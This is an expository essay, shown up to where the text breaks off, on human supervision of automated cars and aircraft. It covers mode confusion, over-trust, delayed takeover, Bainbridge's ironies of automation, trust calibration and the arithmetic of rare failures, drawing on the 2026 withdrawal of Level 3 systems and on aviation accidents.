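# Human oversight of highly automated transport: mode confusion, over-trust and delayed takeover in driving and aviation

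## What it means for automation to exceed its trained operators

*Understanding AI Risks in Transportation* (Yu, Hulse and Irshad, 2024), a white paper that the US Department of Transportation (USDOT) produced with NASA, defines a highly automated transportation system (HATS) as one that uses automation to reach its goals in ways "beyond the understanding, predictability, or possibly even intervention of highly trained operators". The paper's examples include self-driving cars, unmanned aircraft and traffic management systems.

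A person is often still responsible for such a system. Here, "operator" means any such person, whether a pilot, a driver, a safety operator in a test vehicle or a remote worker at a screen. Three problems recur among operators. In mode confusion, the operator is mistaken about what state the automation is in or what it does in that state. In over-trust, the operator thinks the automation is more capable or reliable than it is. In delayed takeover, the operator resumes control too late to prevent harm.

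The definition comes from the Highly Automated Systems Safety Center of Excellence, an office in the US Department of Transportation (USDOT). Congress created it in a December 2019 appropriations act to give every branch of the department one source of expertise on the safety of automated systems. According to USDOT, the centre had 12 specialists in December 2024.

Yu and colleagues cite the centre's website for their sentence, but the website now reads differently. USDOT describes systems whose complexity "many exceed" (presumably meaning "may exceed") what the best-trained operators can understand or predict, and which "may operate beyond their direct intervention". The 2024 wording is hedged only on intervention, while the website's is also hedged on understanding and prediction. Read strictly, the 2024 version covers only systems that a trained operator cannot follow, and few vehicles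 on sale would qualify. The newer version covers any system that its operator might occasionally fail to follow or control, which includes nearly every vehicle with a computer between the person and the wheels. Neither version sets a test, such as a share of events that the operator must fail to explain or a number of seconds within which intervention must be possible. It seems best to read the definition as describing a problem that comes in degrees.

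### Understanding, predictability and intervention

A system can defeat its operator on any one of the three conditions while leaving the other two alone.

Understanding the automation means knowing why it did what it did. If a car brakes hard on an empty motorway, the cause may be a shadow under a bridge or a wrong speed limit in the map. The dashboard shows neither, so the driver learns nothing they can use next time.

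Predictability is whether an operator can tell what the automation will do in the next few minutes. BMW's Personal Pilot L3, formerly sold on the 7 Series, drove the car at up to 60 km/h while the driver looked elsewhere. According to BMWBLOG's *BMW Explains Why It’s Dropping Level 3 Self-Driving Tech* (2026), it did not work in construction zones, at toll plazas, in rain or in wintry weather below 3°C. A driver who knew all these limits could still be unable to tell, on a grey afternoon at 4°C, whether the system would be driving two minutes later.

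An operator can intervene only if they can still change the outcome. Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving requires the driver to watch the road at all times. The US road safety regulator has been examining nine crashes that involved it. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports the regulator's finding that the feature did not detect reduced visibility and failed to alert drivers until just before impact. The inquiry was still open when that report was published and could end without a defect finding. Tesla could fairly reply that a driver who was watching the road, as the system requires, would not have needed the alert. But a driver who had got into the habit of waiting for an alert had no time left to act. In some newer driverless vehicles, the occupant cannot take over the steering because there is no steering wheel.

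Mode confusion begins when an operator misunderstands what the automation is doing. A mode is a state that determines how the automation behaves and how it responds to a given input from the operator. For example, a driver may believe that the car is steering and keeping its distance when only the distance-keeping is on. The car then holds its speed into a bend and drifts out of the lane. Researchers call it an automation surprise when the automation does something unexpected or, as here, fails to do what the operator expected.

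Over-trust is a prediction error in which the operator expects the automation to cope where it will not. Investigators cannot observe this belief directly, but they can observe over-reliance, which is leaving more to the automation than it can do. Yu and colleagues give the example of a driver asleep in a car whose designers had counted on the driver to act in an emergency.

Delayed takeover corresponds to intervention, and here a simple inequality states the problem. Takeover time runs from the takeover request (the signal that the human must resume control), or from the event that demands action, until the operator has control again. The time budget runs from the same request to the point at which nobody can avoid the harm any longer. Intervention fails whenever

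takeover time > time budget.

At 100 km/h, a car covers about 28 metres per second, so a driver who needs five seconds to respond effectively travels about 140 metres first.

The pairing is only rough. A pilot who has lost track of the mode will also take over late, because they have to work out what the aircraft is doing before they can correct it. Many over-trusting drivers have both misunderstood the system and mispredicted its behavior.

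### From controlling to helping at a distance

For most of the history of cars and aircraft, operators moved the controls themselves. Automation has added other jobs. A supervising operator watches the automation steer and is ready to correct it at any moment. An operator on standby may read or watch a film until a takeover request arrives. A remote assistant advises a driverless vehicle without steering it in real time.

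Yu and colleagues describe a general shift from human control to collaboration, in which the person and the system share or trade control during a trip. Some of these arrangements involve little collaboration. People are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right, for reasons psychologists have debated for decades, and a standby driver has to go from doing nothing to doing everything within seconds. The shift can also reverse, as it did in 2026 when two German carmakers withdrew the standby arrangement from their flagship cars and returned customers to supervising the automation.

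For road vehicles the engineering body SAE International has set out the division of labour in a standard called J3016, which has six levels.

| Level | What the automation does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings and momentary help, such as emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Watches the road constantly and corrects |
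| 3 | Does all the driving within its operational design domain | May look away, but must take over on request |
| 4 | Does all the driving within its operational design domain and needs no human fallback there | Nothing, within that domain |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could drive | Nothing |

The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the engineers designed the system. When no human resumes control, the automation performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, usually a controlled stop. At Level 4 the safety case depends on that manoeuvre, because there may be no one in the car to take over.

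Level 2 and Level 3 differ in who has to watch the road. The level numbers don't measure capability, so a Level 2 system that handles city junctions may be much more capable than a Level 3 system that can only follow other cars through a traffic jam. Responsibility also passes from the driver at Level 2 to the technology at Level 3, according to auto motor und sport's *Keine Level-3-Autonomie mehr*. Carmakers have recently blurred this distinction with labels such as "Level 2++", which the standard does not contain. The driver of a "Level 2++" car must watch the road as much as the driver of any other Level 2 car.

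Airline crews don't routinely use a comparable ladder. They work with three main pieces of automation and switch among their modes in flight. The autopilot moves the control surfaces to reach or hold a heading, an altitude or a path. The autothrottle sets engine thrust to hold a speed or deliver a chosen amount of power. The flight management system stores the route and the aircraft's performance data and uses them to calculate a path and speeds, which it passes to the autopilot and autothrottle as targets. Some mode changes happen without anyone touching a switch. For example, when the autopilot is flying a climb to a selected altitude, it switches to holding that altitude once the aircraft reaches it. A short row of abbreviations on the pilot's main display shows the change, and a busy pilot can miss it.

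Yu and colleagues classify the autopilot as "mixed automation", together with lane following and parking assistance in cars. The category fits the machinery, but airline pilots get far more training and support than drivers do. An airline pilot must hold a type rating, a qualification for one type of aircraft, which requires ground school, simulator sessions and an examination. The pilot then has regular checks for as long as they fly that type. They also have a second pilot in the next seat, a written procedure for most failures and, at cruising altitude, usually some time to think. Someone who buys a car with Level 2 automation needs only an ordinary driving licence, which may be thirty years old. No examiner tests whether they know what the system does at a faded lane marking. The dealer may give a demonstration, but the manual is long, and a software update can change the car's behaviour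 after the owner has got used to it.

The phrase "highly trained operators" makes the definition awkward to apply to driving, because it sets the standard at the level of a pilot. Read literally, the definition excludes a Level 2 car whose behaviour a test engineer can explain and predict, even though the person who bought the car may be unable to do either. Most of the people now supervising automation on public roads have had no training for it, so a much simpler system is enough to put them in the position the department describes.

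### The hazards of shared control

Yu and colleagues sort transport systems by who is in control and identify different hazards for each type. Human operators get tired, distracted or drunk, lose skills, and occasionally mean harm. Full automation can do a narrow task well, such as holding a speed, but be bad at choosing the right task on a city street, and it tends to recover poorly from circumstances its designers did not foresee. Mixed systems have both sets of hazards and add others that arise from the interaction between person and machine.

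Their table of sample hazards gives examples of that class, including a transfer of control that nobody wanted and the lack of a transfer when somebody wanted one. Either can leave the operator unable to control the vehicle and may result in a crash. These hazards cannot occur in a car with no automation, or in one that never relies on a human.

It would be easy to conclude that mixed control is the most dangerous arrangement, and the white paper explicitly rejects that inference. Its reasoning follows from how engineers define risk, as the probability of a hazardous event multiplied by the severity of the outcome:

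R = P × S.

An extra class of hazards adds to the total risk, but humans and automation can also reduce the risk by catching each other's mistakes, so the total can rise or fall. This reasoning is sound, but the white paper is a primer and gives no crash rates for any of the three arrangements. Evidence is needed to determine whether drivers and pilots catch enough of the automation's errors to offset the new hazards.

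The automotive safety standard ISO 26262, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, already rates a hazard by its severity, exposure to it and its controllability. If an engineer assumes an alert driver but the real driver is looking at a phone, the rating will overstate how controllable the hazard is.

The white paper then lists seven human considerations. Several of them restate the three conditions from the operator's side.

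- **Situation awareness** means noticing what matters in the surroundings, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The authors apply it in both directions. A driver who does not know the car's state is unready for an emergency, and a car with no measure of the driver's state may hand control to someone who is not looking.
- **Workload** does harm when it is too low as well as when it is too high. The worst case is an operator whom the designers need only in emergencies, because that person goes from idleness to high stress in one step.
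- **Level of trust** also fails in two directions. Too much produces the sleeping driver. Too little might lead an air traffic controller to ignore a tool that would have lightened the work.
- **Understandability** feeds the others, since people who cannot make sense of a system's behaviour will misjudge both how far to trust it and what is going on.
- **Design** covers human errors made long before the trip, such as mislabelled training data or a confusing display.
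- **Security** includes misuse, for example running a system outside the conditions for which its makers intended it.
- **Ethics** takes in accountability, bias and privacy.

The paper does not rank these factors or explain how to measure them, though it notes that one can set off another and that the same factor may affect novice and experienced operators differently. A greater difficulty is that the paper lists operator takeover as a fallback for limiting the damage from an AI failure, yet the operator may not be able to intervene in a system that meets the third condition of the paper's own definition. Takeover cannot count as a safeguard for such a system until someone has shown that it works. The end of the paper comes close to this point, stating that automating human functions reduces people's ability to mitigate hazards and that assessing this lost contribution remains a challenge.

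### What is in use at the end of 2026

Airliners still fly with two pilots, who supervise the automation for most of the route. Designers of smaller aircraft are working to automate more of the pilot's job. USDOT describes one approach, simplified vehicle operations, which automates the low-level piloting tasks that are most prone to error, distract pilots most and rely on skills that fade fastest without practice.

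Cars that steer themselves also usually need a driver to supervise them. Global Times' *MIIT to outline standards for auto designing, R&D verification* (2026) puts the share of new passenger cars in China with Level 2 functions at 64% in the first three quarters of 2025 and 70% in 2026. Some Level 2 systems no longer require hands on the wheel. According to auto motor und sport's *BMW streicht Level 3 im 7er zur Modellpflege*, BMW's newest system allows hands-free motorway driving, changes lanes when the driver confirms with a glance, and uses an onboard camera to check that the driver is paying attention. In two fatal crashes in the United States in 2024, Ford drivers had a similar hands-free system switched on.

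The two German brands that led with Level 3 have largely withdrawn it. Mercedes-Benz was the first to meet the international requirements, in December 2021, and offered Drive Pilot in Germany from May 2022, initially at up to 60 km/h and later at up to 95 km/h. Jacobs's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* reports that the American version cost 2,500 dollars a year and worked only on certain highway sections in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at no more than 40 mph. Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* reports that the company left the system out of the modernised S-Class and EQS, the models that had carried it, and blamed lukewarm demand and high production costs. The old hardware had also reached the limit of its computing power at 95 km/h.

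Mercedes probably still plans to offer Level 3, although reports conflict. Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* reports that the company will skip Level 3 and move to Level 4 some time after 2030. Auto.cz cites several statements from 2026 in which managers said they had not given up on Level 3 and were preparing a version for speeds up to 130 km/h, and company representatives told WardsAuto much the same. Chief executive Ola Källenius expected Level 3 to return within two or three years, but the company has announced no launch date.

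BMW dropped Personal Pilot L3 with the facelift of the 7 Series in spring 2026. It had cost €5,110 in Germany, against €1,450 for the Level 2 system on the smaller iX3, and too few customers bought it. In late November, *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reported that BMW was still not offering it, though development continued.

China is moving cautiously the other way. In December 2025 its industry ministry approved two Level 3 models for sale under tight limits. According to UA.News' *Volkswagen receives China permit to test Level 3 system*, a Changan sedan may use the function at up to 50 km/h on designated expressways in Chongqing, and a BAIC Arcfox sedan at up to 80 km/h on three routes in Beijing. A ministry official said on 22 October 2026 that work on a second batch was under way, Lianhe Zaobao's *中国工信部司长：自动驾驶即将进入商业化推广阶段* (2026) reports.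 With so few cars and such narrow conditions, hardly anyone has everyday experience as a standby driver, and what we know about how people perform in that role comes largely from experiments.

Driverless taxis have grown much faster. Waymo, the American market leader, ran a commercial service in 13 metropolitan areas by 1 September 2026 (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). It provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day, according to data from the state's regulator reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The fleets are still small. Goldman Sachs put the worldwide total at roughly 7,000 commercial robotaxis in 2025 (Global Times, 2026, *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem*). Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and, if Semafor's unnamed sources are right, wants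 20,000 by the end of 2027. Expansion on this scale takes teleoperators as well as cars, as Stumpf (2026) points out in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*.

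## Why people supervise reliable automation poorly

A driver in a Level 2 car and an airline crew in cruise spend most of a trip watching equipment that is working. Decades before cars that steer themselves went on sale, psychologists were arguing that people do this badly. Most of their reasons appear in Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about the control rooms of process plants but includes some examples from the flight deck. The paper draws on earlier findings about skill, memory and attention, rather than a new experiment, to argue that automating the easy parts of a job makes the remaining parts harder.

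### Bainbridge's ironies

The problem starts with which tasks engineers automate. They may regard the operator as unreliable and want to do without one, but they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify. The operator is left with the rest, which Bainbridge describes as "an arbitrary collection of tasks". Nobody chose these tasks to suit human abilities. On a motorway, they might include noticing that roadworks have shifted the lane, obeying a police officer's hand signals and taking over when a sensor fails. The operator also has to deal with the engineers' mistakes, which can be a major source of operating problems.

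There is a reasonable case for leaving people these tasks. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a report on American air traffic control, argues that no designer can foresee everything that will happen in a complex environment, so an experienced person will be needed to handle the rest. Bainbridge agrees that people can be impressive problem solvers when they have time. But she worries that automation deprives them of the practice and knowledge they would need, and that they then have to step in when time is short.

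Between emergencies, the operator's job is to monitor the system. Bainbridge concluded from studies of vigilance, in which people watch for rare signals, that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Operators therefore need an alarm to alert them to problems. But a broken alarm may go unnoticed, because operators stop checking equipment that has worked well for a long time. Making them keep a log is little help, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

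The half-hour figure is not a time limit for driving, because a road gives the driver much more to look at than a vigilance task does, and the scenery changes. But very little of what the driver sees shows whether the automation is about to fail. Automatic control can even hide a growing fault by correcting for it. For example, a car that steers steadily against a soft tyre will hold its lane, and the driver may notice the problem only when the system can no longer compensate. This is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

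Taking over requires skills that monitoring does not exercise. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, whereas a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Without practice, operators lose their sense of when and how much to adjust, so someone who has monitored for years may have become a novice again. They will also find it hard to tell whether a swing in the readings comes from the original fault or from their own clumsy correction. And they usually take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

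Knowledge also fades without practice, because people retrieve best what they use often. They learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. In 1983 many of the people monitoring automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations would not have. Driving may be approaching the same problem. Nearly everyone who now supervises a self-steering car learned to drive without one, but someone who passes the test this year could do most of their motorway driving as a supervisor.

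Operators need to know what the process has been doing in the past few minutes, and plant operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over quickly lacks that knowledge and acts on very little information. Where shutting down is simple and inexpensive, engineers can let the system shut itself down, as when a car stops by itself, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying. For failures that develop within a few seconds, Bainbridge thought only a reliable automatic response would do. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

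Bainbridge considered another irony more serious. The company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asked the operator to check its work. A computer can weigh more variables than a person, and faster, so nobody can check each step of its decisions as it happens. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", since it is unclear why human judgement that was too poor to make the decisions should be good enough to approve them.

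In much of transport, people can supervise calculations they could not do themselves, because checking is often easier than doing. A driver who could never calculate a steering path can still see that the car is heading for a barrier. This is less true when the error is invisible until late, as when a flight management system calculates a descent from a wrongly entered waypoint. The path on the display looks like any other, and a pilot would have to redo the calculation to verify it.

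Boredom also contributes to poor supervision. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual. She thought monitoring was one of the worst kinds of job because it is very dull and very responsible, but gives operators no chance to acquire the skills that the responsibility demands. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may therefore need the greatest investment in training.

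### Situation awareness and the out-of-the-loop problem

Most researchers now use the American engineer Mica Endsley's terms to describe how operators build and lose their understanding of a situation. She divides situation awareness into three levels, unrelated to the SAE levels: perception (there are brake lights ahead), comprehension (the traffic has stopped) and projection (the car will reach the queue in six seconds).

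A supervising driver has to perceive, understand and predict what the automation is doing as well as what is happening on the road. For example, they must see that a small symbol has gone grey, understand that the car has stopped keeping its distance, and realise that it will not brake for the queue. The later steps fail if the driver misses the symbol, but they can also fail because the driver sees it and does not know what it means. Looking at the display more will not fix that second problem.

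An operator who has lost this picture is out of the loop. In slides from 2000, Endsley splits the problem into detecting that the system has failed and working out what state it is in. Both use up available time before the operator does anything useful with the controls. A driver might have their hands on the wheel within two seconds but need several more to work out why they have to take over.

Endsley's *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation* identifies two causes of poor supervision besides the familiar ones, lapses of vigilance and misplaced trust. Automation changes the feedback that reaches the operator, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident. A driver supervising hands-free, for example, cannot feel the tyres lose grip on an icy road as they could when steering by hand. Supervising is also passive, and people process information differently when they are not acting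 on it, so a driver can have their eyes on the road and still be out of the loop.

Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes an "automation conundrum" that applies to cars, aircraft, robots and computer security. The more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to know what is going on and be able to take over. The claim concerns how well operators cope when they are needed, and does not address how often that happens.

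### Using automation too much and too little

Besides drifting out of the loop, operators decide when to switch the automation on and what to leave to it. In 1997, Parasuraman, a psychologist, and Riley, an engineer at the avionics company Honeywell, sorted these decisions into categories the field still uses.

| Term | Meaning | Example from driving |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The operator chooses to switch automation on or off | Switching on lane-keeping for a motorway trip |
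| Misuse | The operator relies on it too much | Reading messages while a Level 2 system steers |
| Disuse | The operator neglects or underuses it | Turning off a collision warning that keeps sounding for nothing |
| Abuse | Designers or managers automate a function without due regard for how people will perform | Selling hands-free steering and assuming that owners will watch the road |

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignored how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose a car needs emergency braking on one trip in 10,000, and its warning sounds on 99% of those trips and on 1% of the others. In 10,000 trips, the driver will hear about 100 false warnings and one real one. A driver who ignored the warning would be right about 99 times in 100, even though an engineer would think its 99% detection rate excellent.

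Ignoring a warning can be fatal. *Transport safety and human factors in the era of automation* (Papadimitriou, Schneider and colleagues, 2020), a review of road, air, sea and rail, cites Parasuraman and Riley's example of a Conrail train that crashed near Baltimore in 1987. The investigation suggested that the crew had ignored visual and audible warnings in the cab.

Under the category of abuse, part of the responsibility falls on people who are nowhere near the vehicle. According to Parasuraman and Riley, abuse makes the operator's role a by-product of the automation, which is close to Bainbridge's complaint about leftover tasks. It can also cause misuse and disuse. A driver who looks away from the road is misusing the system, but the manufacturer may also have abused automation by selling it.

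### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, argue that trust largely explains why some people rely on a system too much and others too little. They define trust as the attitude that someone or something will help a person reach their goals in a situation where the person is uncertain and vulnerable. People need trust because they cannot fully understand a complex system but must still decide how far to depend on it.

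Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, and people over-trust or distrust the automation when their trust is above or below that level. Lee and See add that trust should vary with capability, from one function to another and from one moment to the next. A driver who trusts the car equally in sunshine and in fog may have the right average level of trust over a year but far too much on foggy days.

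A person can base trust in automation on its past performance, on an understanding of how it works, or on knowledge of what its designers built it to do. A driver who knows that a camera reads the lane markings can work out that snow will be a problem before driving in it. Trust based only on good past performance tends to be fragile.

Over-trust and over-reliance are easy to confuse because they often occur together. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, with intentions in between. Workload, self-confidence and the effort of switching the system on also affect reliance. A driver who thinks the car is infallible may still watch the road because a dashboard camera sounds an alert whenever they look away, so they over-trust the car without over-relying on it. Another driver may know that the car can miss a stationary lorry but still answer a message because it is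 from their boss. Explaining the car's limitations to the second driver would not help, because they already know them.

The link between trust and poor monitoring is also weaker than it might seem. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment that used a questionnaire to measure people's general tendency to be complacent about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, high scorers detected 53.4% of its failures and low scorers only 18.7%, although one would expect high scorers to detect fewer. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the circumstances. The simulator studies that Papadimitriou and colleagues review also have mixed results. In one, pilots with more trust monitored less, but in another, drivers' trust did not predict how often they looked at potential hazards.

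### Why experience cannot calibrate trust in rare failures

Even someone who adjusts their trust sensibly needs evidence to adjust it to. For most drivers the evidence is their own trips. Suppose an automated system fails on one trip in 10,000, and each trip is independent of the others. The chance of making *n* trips without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance of failure on each trip. For a driver who has made 500 trips this is

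0.9999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

So the driver has about a 95% chance of never having seen the system fail. If a million such drivers each make one trip a day, they will experience about 1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100 failures a day, and about 95 of those will happen to someone who has never seen one before.

The driver's record is nearly useless for estimating the failure rate. Most drivers of this system would complete 500 trips without a failure, but so would about 8% of drivers of a system fifty times worse, which fails on one trip in 200. The 5% of this system's drivers who have seen a failure are no better informed, because one failure in 500 trips suggests a rate twenty times too high.

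Improving the system makes the problem worse:

| Failure rate per trip | Chance of no failure in 500 trips | Trips needed for an even chance of seeing one | Daily failures among a million drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.7% | 69 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% | 693 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | about 6,900 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | about 69,000 | 10 |

If an automated driving system fails on average once in 100 trips, a driver who makes one trip a day has about an even chance of seeing a failure within ten weeks and learning to be careful. It takes about 19 years to reach the same chance if the system fails once in 10,000 trips, and about 190 years if it fails once in 100,000. After 500 trips without a failure, a driver has almost no way to tell whether the system fails once in 10,000 trips or once in 100,000.

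Real failures are not independent but cluster in bad weather, at roadworks and at awkward junctions, so someone with an easy commute learns even less about them than the calculation implies and will be poorly prepared for a harder drive, such as a holiday trip. Small mistakes could warn drivers of larger ones. If the car often wobbles near faded markings, the driver may guess that it will one day do something worse there. But engineers also remove small mistakes as they improve a system, and some failures happen without any earlier sign.

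Operators therefore cannot learn from personal experience how far to trust automation that rarely fails. The manufacturer can count 100 failures a day across the fleet, but an operator has to learn about them second-hand, from published figures, training or an explanation of how the system works. Airlines can show a pilot a rare failure in a simulator. Bainbridge considers it a mistake to make real automation fail more often to keep people alert, because operators would stop trusting it.

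### The objection from aviation's safety record

Airlines have far fewer fatal accidents per flight today than when Bainbridge was writing, even though cockpits have become more automated. This seems at odds with the claim that automation makes operators much worse at their job. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), says in its *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) that new automation has the potential to "further reduce risks in aviation", but it also expects new risks from very complex systems and from changes to what pilots do.

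Flying also compares well with driving. Papadimitriou and colleagues put deaths in European rail, aviation and shipping at between 0.05 and 0.35 per billion passenger-kilometres, against 5.8 per billion vehicle-kilometres on the road. The units don't quite match, since many cars carry more than one person, but that cannot account for so large a gap. Neither comparison isolates the effect of automation, though, because engines, weather forecasting and crew training improved over the same decades, and aircraft, unlike cars, have traffic controllers to keep them apart.

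Still, automation probably deserves some of the credit, and the theory can allow for that. Let *p* be the chance that the automation fails on a trip in a way that requires rescue, and *q* the chance that the operator then fails to rescue it. The chance of an accident from this cause is

*p* × *q*.

Endsley's conundrum amounts to the claim that as automation fails less often (*p* falls), operators become more likely to miss the rescue when it does fail (*q* rises). Suppose engineers reduce *p* from 1 in 1,000 trips to 1 in 10,000, and operators get so out of practice that *q* rises from 10% to 50%. The accident rate still halves, from 1 in 10,000 trips to 1 in 20,000, even though operators are five times as likely to fail. Only a *q* of 100% would cancel the engineers' improvement completely. The theory predicts that a tenfold improvement in *p* will produce less than a tenfold improvement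 in safety.

Automation can also prevent accidents unrelated to supervision, such as those caused by a tired pilot flying by hand, so total risk can fall while failures of supervision make up a larger share of it. Papadimitriou and colleagues, relying on a source from 1988, attribute 80% of the causes of aviation accidents to humans and note that this share rose as automation spread. The rise fits this prediction but does not prove it, because better engines alone can also raise the human share. The share can rise even when human error causes far fewer accidents. If total accidents fell from 100 to 20, and those due to human error fell from 60 to 16, the human share would rise from 60% to 80%.

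In *Driving automation*, Young, Stanton and Harris counted 25 accidents between 1988 and 2005 that destroyed modern Airbus and Boeing airliners. They classed nine as related to automation, meaning that a mismatch between what the crew and the automation were doing was a direct cause. Those nine account for 669 of the 1,236 deaths in their tables. Problems between crews and automation were therefore a substantial part of the harm that remained in a very safe industry. The count cannot show that this part was growing, because it includes no older aircraft for comparison and does not adjust for the number of aircraft in service. Some of the classifications are also debatable, and Young and colleagues call the link to automation tenuous in the three Boeing cases.

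### Whether "more automation" is the right way to put it

In *Enough Fluff*, William Kaliardos (2022) of the FAA disputes the terms of the whole discussion. One claim he attacks is that because human error contributes to 80% of accidents, replacing people with automation would eliminate most of them. He calls this illogical. Automation introduces its own errors and failures, and when a machine takes over a task, human errors move elsewhere, often to where they do more damage. The 80% figure also leaves out what people do to prevent accidents. A crew that notices and corrects a wrong altitude has contributed to safety, but accident statistics don't include such corrections.

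He dislikes the word "autonomous" for similar reasons. He uses "automate" to mean having hardware and software carry out a function that a person could carry out. An aircraft has hundreds of functions, so "How is that aircraft automated?" has no simple answer, and "autonomous" obscures the matter further. The National Research Council had already distinguished two properties that the word conflates, though a system can have much of one and little of the other. Automation has autonomy if it continues with little input after someone has started it, and authority if the operator cannot override it.

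Much of this supports Bainbridge, who also thought that automation leaves people with different work and different errors. But it counts against the simpler theory that awareness falls as automation rises, because automation may not be a single quantity. Kaliardos argues this using the six SAE levels. He starts with steering, speed control and responding to events, then distinguishes normal from fallback operation, acting from judging whether conditions are suitable, and decisions from actions. That already gives 24 combinations, each of which engineers might assign to the person or the machine.

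Jamieson and Skraaning also question whether models built on levels of automation predict human performance well enough to guide the design of complex workplaces. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, treats automation and human control as separate dimensions and argues that designers should aim for high levels of both. If he is right, Endsley's conundrum describes the systems people have built so far and need not apply to better ones.

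*Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) offers a rival explanation for the failures. It uses aviation examples to argue that the interface often did not show the crew what the automation was doing, including when the automation worked as designed. On this view, the remedy is a better display, and blaming the crew's attention is unfair. This is probably right about many cases, particularly those involving modes. It cannot be the full explanation, because a display only helps someone who is looking at it, and Bainbridge pointed out that operators will not watch a screen for a failure they rarely see.

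### What the theory leaves open

These arguments don't establish a value for *q*. Bainbridge's reasoning would be equally persuasive whether operators missed 1% of failures or 90%, but a human supervisor would be an excellent safeguard at the lower rate and nearly worthless at the higher one. Theory also can't establish how much worse people get at supervising as automation improves, how long they take to recover, or whether trained pilots differ much from ordinary drivers. Researchers can measure some of this in experiments by making automation fail on purpose.

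It is hard to count how often over-reliance on automation contributes to incidents. Papadimitriou and colleagues cite two figures from the same American database, which collects confidential reports of problems from pilots and others in aviation. In one, over-reliance contributed to 77% of incidents, and in the other, to 2.77% of errors of situation awareness. The two figures measure different things, but it seems unlikely that the first applies to the whole database. Even a better count would not give *q*, because that requires the number of times an operator put things right, and people seldom report those cases.

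## How mode confusion arises, shown with formal models

An operator who is awake, willing and watching the instruments can still fail to correct the automation because they are wrong about what it is set to do. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, define a mode error as an action that would be right in one mode but is taken when the device is in another. For example, a typist makes a mode error by typing without noticing that Caps Lock is on. The error requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds differently to the same input in different modes, so Woods and Sarter object to calling it simply human error or machine failure.

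Their evidence came from simulator studies, surveys, incident reports and conversations with pilots, instructors and training managers. One pilot said that "changes can always sneak in unless you stare at it".

### Modes that multiply and change by themselves

Autopilots accumulate modes as manufacturers add features and options over the years, partly to suit different customers, and the pilot has to manage them all. Woods and Sarter found that airlines taught a set of "basic" modes, which differed between airlines, and that pilots learned the rest in service. Modes that did the same job had different names on different flight decks. Sarter and Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, describe this as a consequence of flexibility, since a pilot with more options has to know more about the system and also keep track of which option is active.

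The rules for moving between modes can be harder to learn than the modes themselves. *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (Aviation Today, 2005) reports that researchers from NASA, Honeywell and the University of Colorado counted 289 rules for changes among the vertical modes of a single system. A pilot probably could not recall them all during an approach.

Woods and Sarter call a mode change "indirect" when the autopilot makes it without a direct command. They consider such changes a major cause of problems in how crews interact with automation.

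A mode change that fails to happen can mislead a crew just as badly. In 1983 a Korean Air Lines flight strayed into Soviet airspace, where a fighter shot it down. Aviation Today suggests that the crew may have failed to select the mode that follows the navigation system's track, or may have selected it correctly and not noticed that it had not engaged. In the second case, the autopilot would have kept its existing heading until the aircraft came within 7.5 nautical miles (14 km) of the track, and the radar data indicate that the aircraft never came that close.

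Woods and Sarter distinguish data that is merely available from data whose meaning a busy person can take in easily. They class the mode abbreviations on the pilot's main display as merely available. Crews generally discovered that they had the mode wrong when the aircraft flew past the point where it should have started down, or through the altitude where it should have levelled off, rather than by reading the display. By then there may be little time to recover.

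Flight Safety Foundation (2008) reports that the trade association of American airlines once called for carriers or their pilots to act in the near term against "commonly occurring" mode errors. Pilots can probably do only so much to prevent these errors through effort alone. Woods and Sarter say that telling them to look closely at the abbreviations, or to call out each change, is generally ineffective. They conclude that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the operator doesn't fully understand it, and feedback is weak. Most of the resulting confusions do no harm, because crews are skilled and usually recover.

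### Comparing the machine with the operator's model

That conclusion gives designers a list of possible problems, but it isn't enough to determine whether a particular autopilot can cause mode confusion. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a way to check, and the computer scientist John Rushby developed a similar one. Both methods describe the machine and the operator's understanding of it in the same mathematical form, then compare the two.

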